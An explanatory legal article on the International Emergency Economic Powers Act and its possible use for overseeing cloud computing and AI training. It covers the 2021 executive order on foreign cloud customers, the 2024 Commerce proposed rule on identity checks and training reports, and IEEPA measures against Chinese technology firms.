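# Emergency Economic Powers over Cloud Computing and AI: What IEEPA Allows and Where It Stops

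## What is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA)?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a 1977 United States federal law that lets the President regulate or prohibit economic transactions with a foreign element after declaring a national emergency. It is the main statute behind American economic sanctions. Presidents have used it to freeze the assets of foreign governments and to cut terrorist groups off from banks. In January 2021, the President also used it to claim power over the foreign customers of American cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet.

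That last use brought the Act into debates about artificial intelligence. Developers train large AI models in data centers, often on rented machines, and a President who wanted to block a foreign buyer's access to those machines at short notice would have few other statutes to use. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from a legal research institute, ranks IEEPA third among existing federal powers by likely usefulness for overseeing the most capable AI systems, behind the Defense Production Act and export controls. The memorandum also concludes that a comprehensive licensing regime would need new legislation.

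### Why Congress passed it

IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA) of 1917, a wartime law that gave the President control over dealings with enemy countries. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt cited TWEA to close the nation's banks, although the country was at peace and most of the transactions were domestic. Three days later Congress ratified the closure and extended the law to any national emergency that a President declared. Later Presidents used old declarations for new purposes. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson limited American companies' investment abroad under an emergency that Harry Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. According to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service history (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a Senate committee found in the 1970s that the country had technically been in a state of emergency since March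 9, 1933. TWEA set no time limit on emergencies, required no report to Congress, and gave Congress no means of ending an emergency.

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976, which governs how a President declares, renews and ends an emergency. The following year it confined TWEA to wartime again and wrote IEEPA, which grants narrower powers, for emergencies short of war. A Senate report on the bill listed the powers Congress was withholding, including the power to take title to property and the power to "regulate purely domestic economic transactions". The second limit matters a good deal for any attempt to use IEEPA against an American company working on its own computers. The House committee wrote that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief", but they have not been so in later practice.

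### How a President uses it

The President can use IEEPA only against a threat that is "unusual and extraordinary" and that endangers the country's economy, its security or its foreign policy. The threat must also have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". Under that wording, a danger that arose entirely inside an American laboratory would not qualify. But the President himself judges whether a threat meets the standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* notes that no agency has to investigate or make findings of fact before he acts, which sets IEEPA apart from the ordinary trade statutes.

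The President then declares a national emergency under the NEA. He must send the declaration to Congress immediately, publish it in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and specify which statutes he means to use. IEEPA adds duties of its own. He must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", and once he has declared the emergency he must report on:

- the circumstances that call for the use of the power
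- why they amount to an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad
- which powers he will use and what he will do with them
- why those actions are necessary
- which foreign countries they concern, and why

Further reports follow at least every six months. None of these duties gives Congress a vote before the measures take effect.

Usually one executive order both declares the emergency and sets the prohibitions. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), which President Trump signed on August 26, is a recent example that addresses foreign-made equipment in the high-voltage electricity grid. Such an order delegates the work to a cabinet department. Treasury handles most sanctions through its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and Commerce handles many technology measures. The grid order assigned the work to the Secretary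 of Energy.

The department writes regulations to fill in the order. Mondaq's *New Restrictions On Foreign-Sourced Power Equipment*, a lawyers' guide to the grid order, notes that the order took effect at once for transactions begun after August 26, but that its prohibitions depend on determinations by the Department of Energy. The department had 120 days to write the rules, which puts the deadline at about December 24, 2026. A President can also act faster. The first IEEPA order, on November 14, 1979, declared an emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran and blocked Iranian government property the same day.

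Regulations alone are seldom enough, because sanctions usually target specific people and companies. Officials must also name those targets, which is called designation. For instance, a September 2001 order lets the State Department and Treasury designate groups as global terrorists. Most designations put the target on OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals, and nobody under US jurisdiction may then deal in the target's property without a license. A general license permits a whole class of transactions, such as winding down existing contracts, while a specific license permits one applicant to do one thing. Licenses let officials issue a very broad prohibition quickly and add exceptions later.

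### The central power, word by word

The core of IEEPA is one long sentence, section 1702(a)(1)(B) of title 50 of the US Code. (The subparagraph before it covers foreign exchange, bank payments and the movement of currency and securities.) The sentence opens with a list of verbs, each allowing a different kind of order.

| Verb in the statute | What it lets the President do | Imagined use on a foreign customer's cloud account |
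|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Demand records and answers | The provider must tell officials who opened the account |
| Block during an investigation | Freeze property before reaching any conclusion | The provider suspends the account while officials trace its owner |
| Regulate | Attach conditions | The provider may keep the customer only after checking its identity |
| Direct and compel | Order someone to take a positive step | The provider must move the customer's prepaid balance to a frozen account |
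| Nullify, void | Cancel rights that already exist | A five-year rental contract loses its force |
| Prevent, prohibit | Forbid a dealing | The provider may not sell the customer any more capacity |

In the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Congress added the power to block property during an investigation. This is the most useful of IEEPA's powers in an emergency because officials can freeze property before proving their case. The Supreme Court held in 2026 that IEEPA does not include the power to impose tariffs.

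The President may apply these powers to the acquisition, holding, use, transfer, import or export of property, to "dealing in" it, to the exercise of any right over it, and to "transactions involving" it. The wording is very broad, and "use" alone would seem to cover running a program on a machine. But every item on the list concerns property, and IEEPA contains no general power to forbid an activity because it is dangerous. An official has to identify the property that somebody is holding, using or selling.

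The property must also have a foreign connection. The statute reaches property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". A foreign company that owns a building in Texas plainly has such an interest, but it is harder to say how slight an interest is enough. The main prohibition in the August 2026 grid order includes the same requirement, as Mondaq's guide *Executive Order 14421* shows. But the order also allows the Department of Energy to demand the removal of equipment that American utilities have already installed. National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment* calls it unresolved whether IEEPA covers equipment that a US utility owns outright, with no continuing foreign interest. The same doubt applies to foreign-made AI chips that an American AI company owns outright.

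IEEPA's powers apply only if the person acting or the property involved is subject to U.S. jurisdiction. That includes an American cloud company, even if its data centers are abroad, and a server in Virginia, regardless of who owns it.

Blocking freezes property but leaves title with the owner. Since 2001, IEEPA has also let the President confiscate foreign property, but only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has come under foreign attack, and only from those he determines had a part in the hostilities or attack. Casey and colleagues found one apparent use of this power up to January 2024: George W. Bush took over Iraqi state assets in March 2003.

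Section 1702(b) places four kinds of dealing beyond the President's reach under the Act:

- personal communications that transfer nothing of value
- donations of articles such as food, clothing and medicine to relieve suffering
- the import or export of information and informational materials
- transactions ordinarily incident to travel

Each exemption has qualifications, and the one for informational materials has obvious importance for software and AI models.

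### Penalties

A company that breaks an IEEPA order or regulation risks a civil penalty for each violation. Treasury's sanctions rules, as republished on CustomsMobile, set the maximum at a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC set the fixed sum at $377,700 (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies normally raise such figures for inflation every year, but they did not for 2026 because a government shutdown had left statisticians without price data for October 2025. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Vought (2026) told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts.

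Once a transaction exceeds $188,850, the maximum penalty is twice its value, so the fixed sum hardly matters for large cloud contracts. A provider that sold $10 million of computing time to a blocked customer in one transaction would face a maximum penalty of $20 million. OFAC does not always seek the maximum. Under its enforcement guidelines, if a company reports its own violation and OFAC does not consider the case egregious, the penalty calculation starts at half the transaction's value, capped at $188,850. If the case is egregious and the company did not report it, the calculation starts at the full statutory maximum.

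Violating an order is a crime only if done willfully, as is attempting or conspiring to violate one. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The prison term is probably the stronger deterrent for a cloud provider's compliance staff, and it helps explain why companies tend to obey an IEEPA order before disputing it.

### How long emergencies last

Under the NEA, an emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the President publishes a notice of renewal and sends it to Congress. Renewal is routine. The Iranian emergency of 1979 is still in force, and the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), a notice of November 3, extends it for another year. Its one-sentence justification is that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements they made in January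 1981. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* reports that every President since George W. Bush has renewed the emergencies Bush declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

National emergencies sometimes lapse. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records that a second Iranian emergency, declared in 1995, technically expired for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. The Biden administration let President Trump's first emergency over the electricity grid, declared in May 2020, expire.

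Congress can end an emergency, though not easily. The NEA originally allowed Congress to do so by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the President's signature. After a 1983 Supreme Court decision made this procedure unconstitutional, Congress replaced it in 1985 with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Between 2019 and January 2024, members introduced 15 resolutions to end emergencies, five of them involving IEEPA. As of January 2024, no emergency under the NEA had ended without the President's consent.

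In an update of September 1, 2025, Casey and colleagues counted 77 emergencies declared under IEEPA, 46 of them still in effect, up from 69 and 39 in January 2024. The Brennan Center lists two more from January 2026, one on Venezuelan oil revenue and one on Cuba. The grid emergency of August 2026 brings the total to at least 80. As of early 2024, the emergencies had lasted nearly nine years on average.

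Early emergency declarations dealt with particular countries, but since 1990 Presidents have also declared emergencies over problems with no fixed location, such as weapons proliferation and terrorism. One of these, declared in April 2015, concerns malicious cyber activity, and President Trump renewed it in March 2026. A standing emergency saves time. When the White House wanted powers over foreign cloud customers in January 2021, it amended the 2015 order instead of declaring a new emergency.

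### Cloud computing, compute and training runs

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the most basic form of cloud computing. A provider such as Amazon or Microsoft owns data centers and rents out processing, storage and network connections. The customer picks machines and runs whatever software it chooses on them, paying by the hour or under a longer contract. The provider can see who pays the bill and how much capacity the customer uses, but not necessarily what the software is doing. A customer in Shanghai can rent a machine in Virginia without any hardware crossing a border.

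Compute means the computing power behind AI. Most of it comes from specialized chips, which developers link together by the thousand to work on one problem. People in the field measure the work in arithmetic operations and a chip's speed in operations per second. A company can build its own data center or rent compute through IaaS. This difference matters under IEEPA because a foreign customer's rental contract creates a foreign interest, which may be absent when an American company uses its own machines.

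A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Chips process text or other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 3,200 years on one chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Spread over 20,000 such chips, it would take 58 days, and longer in practice because chips don't run at full speed throughout. During those weeks or months, an order to the owner of the chips could interrupt the run. Once it is over, the developer has a file of weights, which anyone with access can copy to another country in hours.

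## What did the 2021 order on foreign cloud customers do?

Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. It also let Commerce block some of those customers. Nearly six years later, neither part has changed what a cloud company must do. Commerce did not propose the identity rule until January 2024 and appears never to have finalized it. Under the order, Commerce cannot block anyone until 180 days after it finalizes that rule. But the proposal did set out in detail how the government could use IEEPA to learn that a foreign company was training a large AI model on American machines.

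### From hackers to cloud accounts

The order rests on the cyber emergency that President Obama declared on April 1, 2015, in Executive Order 13694, which lets Treasury block the property of people behind serious cyberattacks from abroad. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), this year's renewal notice, describes the threat as the "increasing prevalence and severity" of malicious cyber activity that originates outside the United States or is directed by people there.

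Blocking works only against people whom officials can name. If a hacker rents a server under a false name, attacks from it for a few days and then moves to another, Treasury has nobody to put on a list. The Trump administration issued *Executive Order 13984* (2021) to address this problem. According to its opening paragraph, foreign hackers who use American cloud servers have switched servers and destroyed the evidence by the time officials obtain information through legal process. Foreign resellers make hackers even harder to identify because they buy capacity from an American provider and rent it out again, so the provider may know the reseller but not its customers.

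The order's definitions are broad. An IaaS product is any service, including a free trial, that provides "fundamental computing resources" on which customers can run their own software. The customer may get part of a machine or all of it, and the provider may or may not help manage it. A company that rents ten thousand AI chips is therefore in the same category as a hobbyist who rents one small server. Web-based email is excluded because customers cannot load their own software. An account is a "formal business relationship" for supplying an IaaS product, with a record of the transactions.

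A US provider is any "United States person" that offers an IaaS product. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under American law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. An American company's data center in Frankfurt is covered because a product counts as American if a US person owns it or if it operates on US territory. The same definition determines who is a foreign customer, so a Chinese citizen who opens an account from an apartment in Boston is not a foreign person under the order, and neither is a Delaware company that a Chinese firm has set up to rent servers.

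### Identity checks and special measures

Section 1 gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days, until July 18, 2021, to propose regulations on identity checks. At a minimum, a provider would have to keep the following records on each foreign customer:

- name, address and national identification number
- means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- email address and telephone number
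- the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with dates and times

The last item is probably the most useful to an investigator, because a hacker can more easily invent a name than hide every connection. The Secretary also had to avoid placing an "undue burden" on providers. The Secretary could exempt a provider, a type of account or a type of customer, for instance where good security practices already deterred abuse.

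Section 2 of the order sets out two "special measures," which are bans or conditions on foreign accounts. For each measure, the Secretary needs "reasonable grounds" for a different finding.

| | Measure against a country | Measure against a person |
|---|---|---|
| Required finding | A significant number of foreign persons there offer US cloud products that hackers use, or obtain such products for hacking themselves | A foreign person has an established pattern of doing either |
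| What Commerce may do | Prohibit, or attach conditions to, accounts held by foreign persons located in that country | Prohibit, or attach conditions to, that person's accounts in the United States |
| What Commerce must weigh | How hackers there obtained US products, how much hacking comes from the country, and whether it helps US investigators | How far the person's business is legitimate, and whether a milder step would be enough |

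Before making either finding, the Secretary must consult the Secretaries of State, Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must also consider whether the measure would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage.

The country measure is the harsher of the two, since it can shut out a hospital or a university along with the hackers. But Commerce can use either measure only to address malicious cyber-enabled activities, which the Trump administration defined as unauthorized acts that seek to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. Training a powerful AI model doesn't meet that definition, so Commerce could not use a special measure against a foreign AI developer merely because its next model looked dangerous. It would need evidence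 of hacking, either by that developer or by a significant number of others in the same country.

Under section 2(e), the Secretary may not require providers to carry out any special measure until 180 days after issuing the final identity regulations under section 1. The 180 days do not begin until those final regulations are issued. The delay comes from the order, not from IEEPA, so a President could remove it by amending the order, which would matter in a crisis.

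### How AI training came into it

The Department of Commerce missed the July 2021 deadline. On September 24, 2021, it published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, an advance notice (a request for views before an agency drafts a rule). The notice drew 21 comments, and Commerce then went more than two years without proposing a rule.

In the meantime, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety on October 30, 2023. Two of its provisions extended the cloud scheme. Section 4.2(c) told Commerce to require American cloud providers to report whenever a foreign person used their machines to train a large model whose capabilities "could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Each report had to give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Commerce would set and update the technical conditions that put a model in that class.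 Under section 4.2(d), providers would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities.

The phrase about malicious cyber activity had a legal purpose. IEEPA requires a declared emergency, and Biden did not declare a new one over AI. By limiting the reports to models that could help with hacking, he could treat them as a further step under the 2015 cyber emergency, and the White House still lists the relevant part of his order that way. As a result, a model that was dangerous for another reason, such as helping to design biological weapons, would be covered only if it could also help with hacking. In practice, the most capable general models can usually do some of both.

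### The 2024 proposed rule

Commerce combined the two orders in one proposal on January 29, 2024. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that also administers export controls. Its two main parts are identity checks and training reports, and it also includes a procedure for special measures.

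Every provider would write and follow a customer identification program. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out in its announcement that other industries already have similar "know your customer" rules. The provider would first find out whether a new customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who owns at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. If all of them were US persons, the provider could stop there. Otherwise, it would collect the identifying details, verify them before opening the account, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

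The ownership test partly closes the gap created by the Delaware company. The company would still be a US person, but its account would fall under the rule if a foreign individual controlled it. The test also means that American customers would have to give their details, because a provider cannot establish that a customer is American without asking.

BIS would let providers verify customers through documents, other methods or both, as long as they reached a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was. Each provider's program would have to specify when to refuse, restrict, monitor or close an account if the provider could not reach that belief. The provider would certify its program to Commerce every year and supply a copy within ten days of a request. BIS expected to give companies about a year to comply.

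The proposal would apply to far more than the companies that rent out AI chips. BIS read the definition of IaaS to include content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their visitors), proxy services and the systems that translate domain names into numerical addresses. American resellers would also count as providers. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers would not, but a subsidiary that resold its parent's capacity might come under the rules for foreign resellers.

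#### Foreign resellers

American regulators have limited power over a reseller in another country, so BIS put the duty on the American company that supplies it. A provider could do business only with foreign resellers whose identification programs met the same standard. It would send Commerce a list of them and certify their programs each year. If evidence showed a reseller had no working program, or was not making a good-faith effort to keep hackers out, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have 30 days to end the relationship once it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem.

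The arrangement resembles how sanctions work abroad, where foreign companies comply because they would otherwise lose their American suppliers. BIS could not say how many resellers the arrangement would affect, and providers treat the number as a business secret.

#### Training reports

A provider would have to file a report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that results or could result in the training of a covered model. BIS took its definition of knowledge from the export control rules. It includes awareness that such a transaction is highly probable, and officials may infer it when a provider deliberately avoids the facts, for example by not asking why a customer wants several thousand AI chips.

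The bureau gave four examples of transactions that would require a report:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a covered model on an American provider's machines.
- An American company invests in a foreign one, partly in the form of cloud credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will spend them on training such a model.
- An American company trains a model for a foreign client, and partway through the work finds that the model will be more capable than planned and will meet the conditions.
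- An American company trains a covered model for a foreign client on machines in a building that a third company owns.

The third example addresses the difficulty that developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do. The fourth shows that the American company doing the training has to file, not the owner of the building.

BIS never settled which models would count. Its draft definition starts from the "dual-use foundation model". The Biden order uses that term for a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition also covers models with other "technical parameters of concern". Both kinds of model must have capabilities that could aid or automate some part of a cyberattack, with examples ranging from finding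 software flaws to generating disinformation. BIS was to set the exact conditions in separate interpretive rules, which might include a threshold for training compute. Without a threshold, a provider could not tell from the proposal which customers it would have to report.

The provider would have 15 days from the transaction, or from learning of it, to file a report. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its American provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. If Commerce asked follow-up questions, the provider would have another 15 days to answer them.

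Besides the customer's identity and payment details, the report would give the estimated number of operations in the run, the expected start and finish dates and the type of AI chip. It would also describe how the developer protects the model's weights and any incidents of unauthorized access to them in the previous four years. A foreign developer might hesitate to tell its cloud company about such incidents, let alone the US government.

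These reports would inform the government but give it no control over the run, since the proposal does not require the customer to wait for approval or pause work when a report is filed. How much warning Commerce got would depend on the contract. If a customer signed up in advance for one specific run, the report could arrive before the run started. A customer that already rented a large block of capacity could begin without a new contract, and the provider might not realize for weeks that the run was under way. The 10²⁶-operation run described earlier would take 58 days on 20,000 chips, so it would be about half over if a reseller's report arrived on the thirtieth day.

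#### Special measures in the proposal

BIS also wrote a procedure for special measures. Commerce could open an investigation itself or act on a referral from another agency or a provider. The Secretary would publish an unclassified explanation and notify two committees of Congress within ten days. A measure could last more than 365 days only if the Secretary renewed it.

The draft contradicts itself about when a measure would begin. In the introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that a determination would take effect 30 days after publication. One paragraph of the regulation imposes the measure as soon as the Secretary issues the determination, while another gives providers 180 days before they must act on it. The 2021 order contains only one 180-day wait, counted from the final identity rule. If BIS had kept the 180-day delay, it would have applied to every special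 measure, giving a foreign customer time to finish a training run and copy the weights abroad.

A smaller discrepancy is that the order limits the measure against a person to accounts "in the United States", while the draft regulation leaves those words out. The omission would let Commerce reach an account that an American provider maintains at an overseas data center.

The order does not mention penalties, so BIS proposed to apply the penalties in IEEPA. A provider that failed to set up an identification program or report a training run it knew about would face the same maximum fines as a company that broke sanctions.

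#### Costs

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that compliance would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the bureau did not know how many companies it would regulate. For the low figure, it assumed about 25 providers, 20 of which would need a new program. For the high figure, it added 1,812 telecommunications resellers, although it thought most of them do not resell cloud services.

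BIS's assumption about customers is harder to defend. It assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking, and that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. Yet the same document describes a market dominated by four large providers, and a global cloud company presumably signs up far more than 1,000 foreign customers a year. Checking a million new foreign accounts at $39 each would cost one company $39 million. Automation would reduce that, but the low estimate is still very unlikely to be right. BIS did not put a dollar value on the benefits because it lacked data on how often attackers use American cloud services.

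### Objections

The oldest objection, which several commenters raised in 2021, is that hackers are skilled enough to get past the identity checks meant to stop them. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, agreed with the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but expected the proposed methods to be ineffective.

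This objection is much stronger for hacking than for AI training. A hacker may need only one cheap server for a weekend and can pay for it with a stolen card. An AI developer needs thousands of expensive chips for weeks, and few providers would supply them without knowing who would pay. A determined government could still hide behind a chain of companies, but it would have to deceive a supplier with a strong commercial reason to look closely. The identity checks are therefore easier to justify for AI training, which Biden added, than for hacking, the reason Trump ordered them in 2021.

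Companies also warned that honest AI developers would move to providers outside the United States to avoid the checks, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a law firm's summary of the 2024 comments. How serious that risk is depends on what those providers can offer. A small developer could switch easily, but one that needed a very large cluster of advanced chips would have fewer places to go. If the developers the government most wanted to watch left, Commerce could no longer monitor them, and the United States could no longer cut them off.

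Other objections concerned cost and privacy. Some companies told Commerce that they already had security measures against abuse and that more would only add expense. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" and wrote that the proposal had "fatal flaws". It expected the proposal to harm a wide range of companies, users who care about the security of their personal and commercial information, and ultimately national security. According to Akin Gump, some commenters wanted Commerce to drop the disclosure requirements entirely, and others wanted it to cover fewer products and companies.

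BIS had already answered some of these points, because the 2021 comments had raised them too. It dropped the national identification number, which the order had listed, as too burdensome to collect and verify. It let each provider design a program to suit its own size and risks, and let American resellers adopt their supplier's program. It also offered an exemption, which did not cover the training reports, to providers with a good program for detecting abuse. But it refused to exempt small companies as a group, reasoning that hackers could use even a small provider to attack an entire network. It answered the complaint that customers would leave with little more than a promise to weigh competitive harm before imposing a special measure.

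The 2024 comments seem to have received no formal answer. Agencies normally respond to comments when they publish the final rule, and Akin Gump expected a final rule to follow.

### What is still in force

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 but left his own 2021 order in place. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the cloud rule as proposed but not enacted in a copy collected in March 2025. Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the rule since then. The 2021 order set a deadline for proposing regulations but none for finishing them, so Commerce is not obviously in breach of it.

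The cyber emergency is still in effect, and the White House notice of March 24, 2026, lists Executive Order 13984 among the steps Presidents have taken under it. The notice also lists Biden's AI order and marks it as revoked.

Commerce could therefore still finish the identity rule and begin using special measures 180 days later. The training reports would be harder to defend, because the next President withdrew the request for them. Commerce might argue that the 2021 order is enough by itself, since it lets the Secretary use any IEEPA power necessary for its purposes and refers generally to record-keeping for foreign transactions. The 2024 proposal also cites the 2021 order, but not the AI order, in its list of legal authorities. But the 2021 order is about catching hackers and does not mention AI, so a provider that objected to reporting its customers' training runs would have a fair argument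 that Commerce had exceeded the order. The checks on resellers' customers would be easier to defend, because the 2021 order specifically identifies foreign resellers as a problem.

When BIS decided in November 2026 to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in overseas data centers, it relied on export control law instead, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

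### Whom the cyber sanctions reach now

Treasury's power to block hackers' property under the 2015 order has had a more active life than the cloud rule. On January 16, 2025, four days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144, which rewrote the description of the people whom Treasury may target. The text in the Federal Register covers those responsible for cyber activity from abroad that threatens US national security, foreign policy or the economy and that involves any of the following:

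- harming computers that support critical infrastructure, or disrupting the services it provides
- making a computer or network unavailable, or corrupting the information on it
- stealing money, trade secrets or personal data for profit or commercial advantage
- tampering with information in order to interfere with elections
- ransomware attacks on the United States, its allies or their citizens and companies

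Treasury may also target people abroad who knowingly profit from stolen data, and anyone involved in foreign attempts to break into American or allied computers if those attempts pose a significant threat. The theft of an AI company's model weights would fit several of these descriptions.

Another clause covers anyone who has provided "goods or services" in support of such activity. Unlike the clause on stolen data, it does not require that the person knew about the activity. A foreign reseller that rented servers to a ransomware gang could have its own property blocked, even if it did not know what the servers were for.

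Biden's text applied to "any person". The cyber activity had to come from abroad or be directed by people there, but the person sanctioned did not have to be foreign, so the text covered an American who helped a foreign gang. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14306* (2025), signed on June 6, amended the 2015 order again. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation’s Cybersecurity* lists directing the cyber sanctions toward foreign malicious actors as one of the order's aims. An American cloud company that had hosted a hacker is now unlikely to be sanctioned, although it would still have to freeze the hacker's account once Treasury had sanctioned the hacker.

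Treasury can use this power without an identity rule or a 180-day wait. Once it designates a foreign hacker, American providers must stop serving that customer immediately. But a provider that has never checked who rents its servers may not know that a customer is on the sanctions list.

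## How has IEEPA been used against Chinese technology firms?

Since 2019, Presidents have used IEEPA to restrict four kinds of dealings with Chinese technology companies: buying their products, trading their shares, investing in their start-ups and giving them access to Americans' personal data. None of these measures stops an American cloud company from renting servers to a Chinese AI developer. The Entity List restrictions on Huawei, the best-known American measure against a Chinese company, are export controls and are not based on IEEPA.

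### Export controls and IEEPA

On May 15, 2019, President Trump signed an IEEPA order on communications equipment that lets the Commerce Department limit what Americans buy from companies like Huawei. The next day, Commerce added Huawei to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and institutions that nobody may supply with controlled American goods, software or technology without a license. The two measures are easy to confuse because they came a day apart, but the Entity List limits what Huawei can buy from American suppliers.

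Export controls had no permanent statute until August 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act. The previous law had expired in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency over the lapse and used IEEPA to keep the old regulations in force, and his successors renewed the emergency every year.

In April 2018, Commerce barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker that had broken the terms of an earlier settlement. The ban was one of the harshest American measures against a Chinese technology company. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. It agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, and Commerce lifted the ban in July. The ban rested on IEEPA only because Congress had not yet replaced the export law.

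| Measure | Legal basis | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Export Control Reform Act | Supplying a listed company with controlled goods, software or technology |
| Order 13873 (2019) | IEEPA | Buying or using risky technology from a foreign adversary |
| Orders 13959 (2020) and 14032 (2021) | IEEPA | Trading in a listed company's securities |
| Order 14105 (2023) | IEEPA, with a separate statute since December 2025 | Investing in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies |
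| Order 14117 (2024) | IEEPA | Giving Chinese companies access to bulk data about Americans |

All four IEEPA measures clearly involve the foreign interest that the statute requires, because a Chinese company is selling the product, issuing the shares or signing the contract. The measures are therefore weak precedents for an order against an American company that trains a model on its own machines.

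### Chinese products in American networks

Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed on May 15, 2019, declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in American communications technology. It lets Commerce prohibit Americans from acquiring, importing, installing or using a product or service designed, made or supplied by a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction, if the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk, for instance of sabotage. The order treats a contract to provide a service as a sufficient foreign interest, a reading that would help a President who wanted to regulate cloud contracts.

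Commerce wrote the review procedure in January 2021. Officials examine a transaction, consult other agencies and issue an initial determination. The companies then have 30 days to respond or offer safeguards. Commerce then prohibits the transaction or allows it, with or without conditions. It has 180 days to complete the review and can extend that deadline.

Commerce first used the order to ban a company's products in June 2024, when it prohibited the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky from selling to American customers. Kaspersky then closed its American business. Commerce has also used the order to regulate a whole class of products. A January 2025 rule bars Chinese and Russian software and communications hardware from internet-connected cars, starting with software in the 2027 model year. Trump's 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat relied on the same emergency, but courts blocked them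 and President Biden revoked them.

These powers could cover a very wide range of technology. Harrell (2025), in *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data*, pointed out that restrictions on connected technology could in principle affect toasters and thermostats, because these now connect to the internet. Commerce's 2021 rule specifically covered technology integral to AI, so the department could review a Chinese chatbot with American users. Banning the chatbot would protect those users but do little about a model that a Chinese company trained and used in China.

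### Shares in military-linked companies

On November 12, 2020, Executive Order 13959 barred Americans from buying the publicly traded securities of companies that the Pentagon had linked to the Chinese military. Two of those companies, Xiaomi and Luokung, won early court rulings against their listings. In June 2021, President Biden's Executive Order 14032 replaced the Pentagon's list with a Treasury list that initially named 59 companies. Treasury can add a company that operates in China's defense or surveillance technology sector, or one that owns or is owned by such a company.

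Americans may not buy or sell the shares or bonds of a company on the order's list, or funds and derivatives that give exposure to them. This ban is much narrower than blocking, because Americans can still trade goods and services with the company unless another law forbids it. The ban also does not automatically extend to the company's subsidiaries. The order does not prohibit an American cloud provider from renting servers to any company on the list.

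SenseTime, a Hong Kong company known for facial recognition, is the main AI example. Treasury added it to the list on December 10, 2021, the day it was due to price its first public share sale. Treasury said it did so because a SenseTime subsidiary had developed software that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on identifying Uyghurs. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded. It postponed the sale, excluded American investors and began trading in Hong Kong on December 30. It raised about $740 million, compared with the maximum of $767 million originally planned.

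Treasury added three more Chinese facial recognition companies, Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu, to its list six days after adding SenseTime. The Pentagon still publishes its own list under a different law. In June 2026 it accused Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of supporting the Chinese military, according to Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. That accusation alone does not stop Americans from buying the companies' shares.

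### Investment and the compute thresholds

Biden's Executive Order 14105, of August 9, 2023, dealt with private investment. Its rationale is that American investors bring more than money. The US Treasury Department's final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), lists managerial help, access to talent and a better reputation among the benefits that a Chinese start-up might gain. The rule took effect on January 2, 2025, and covers semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. So far it applies only to China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

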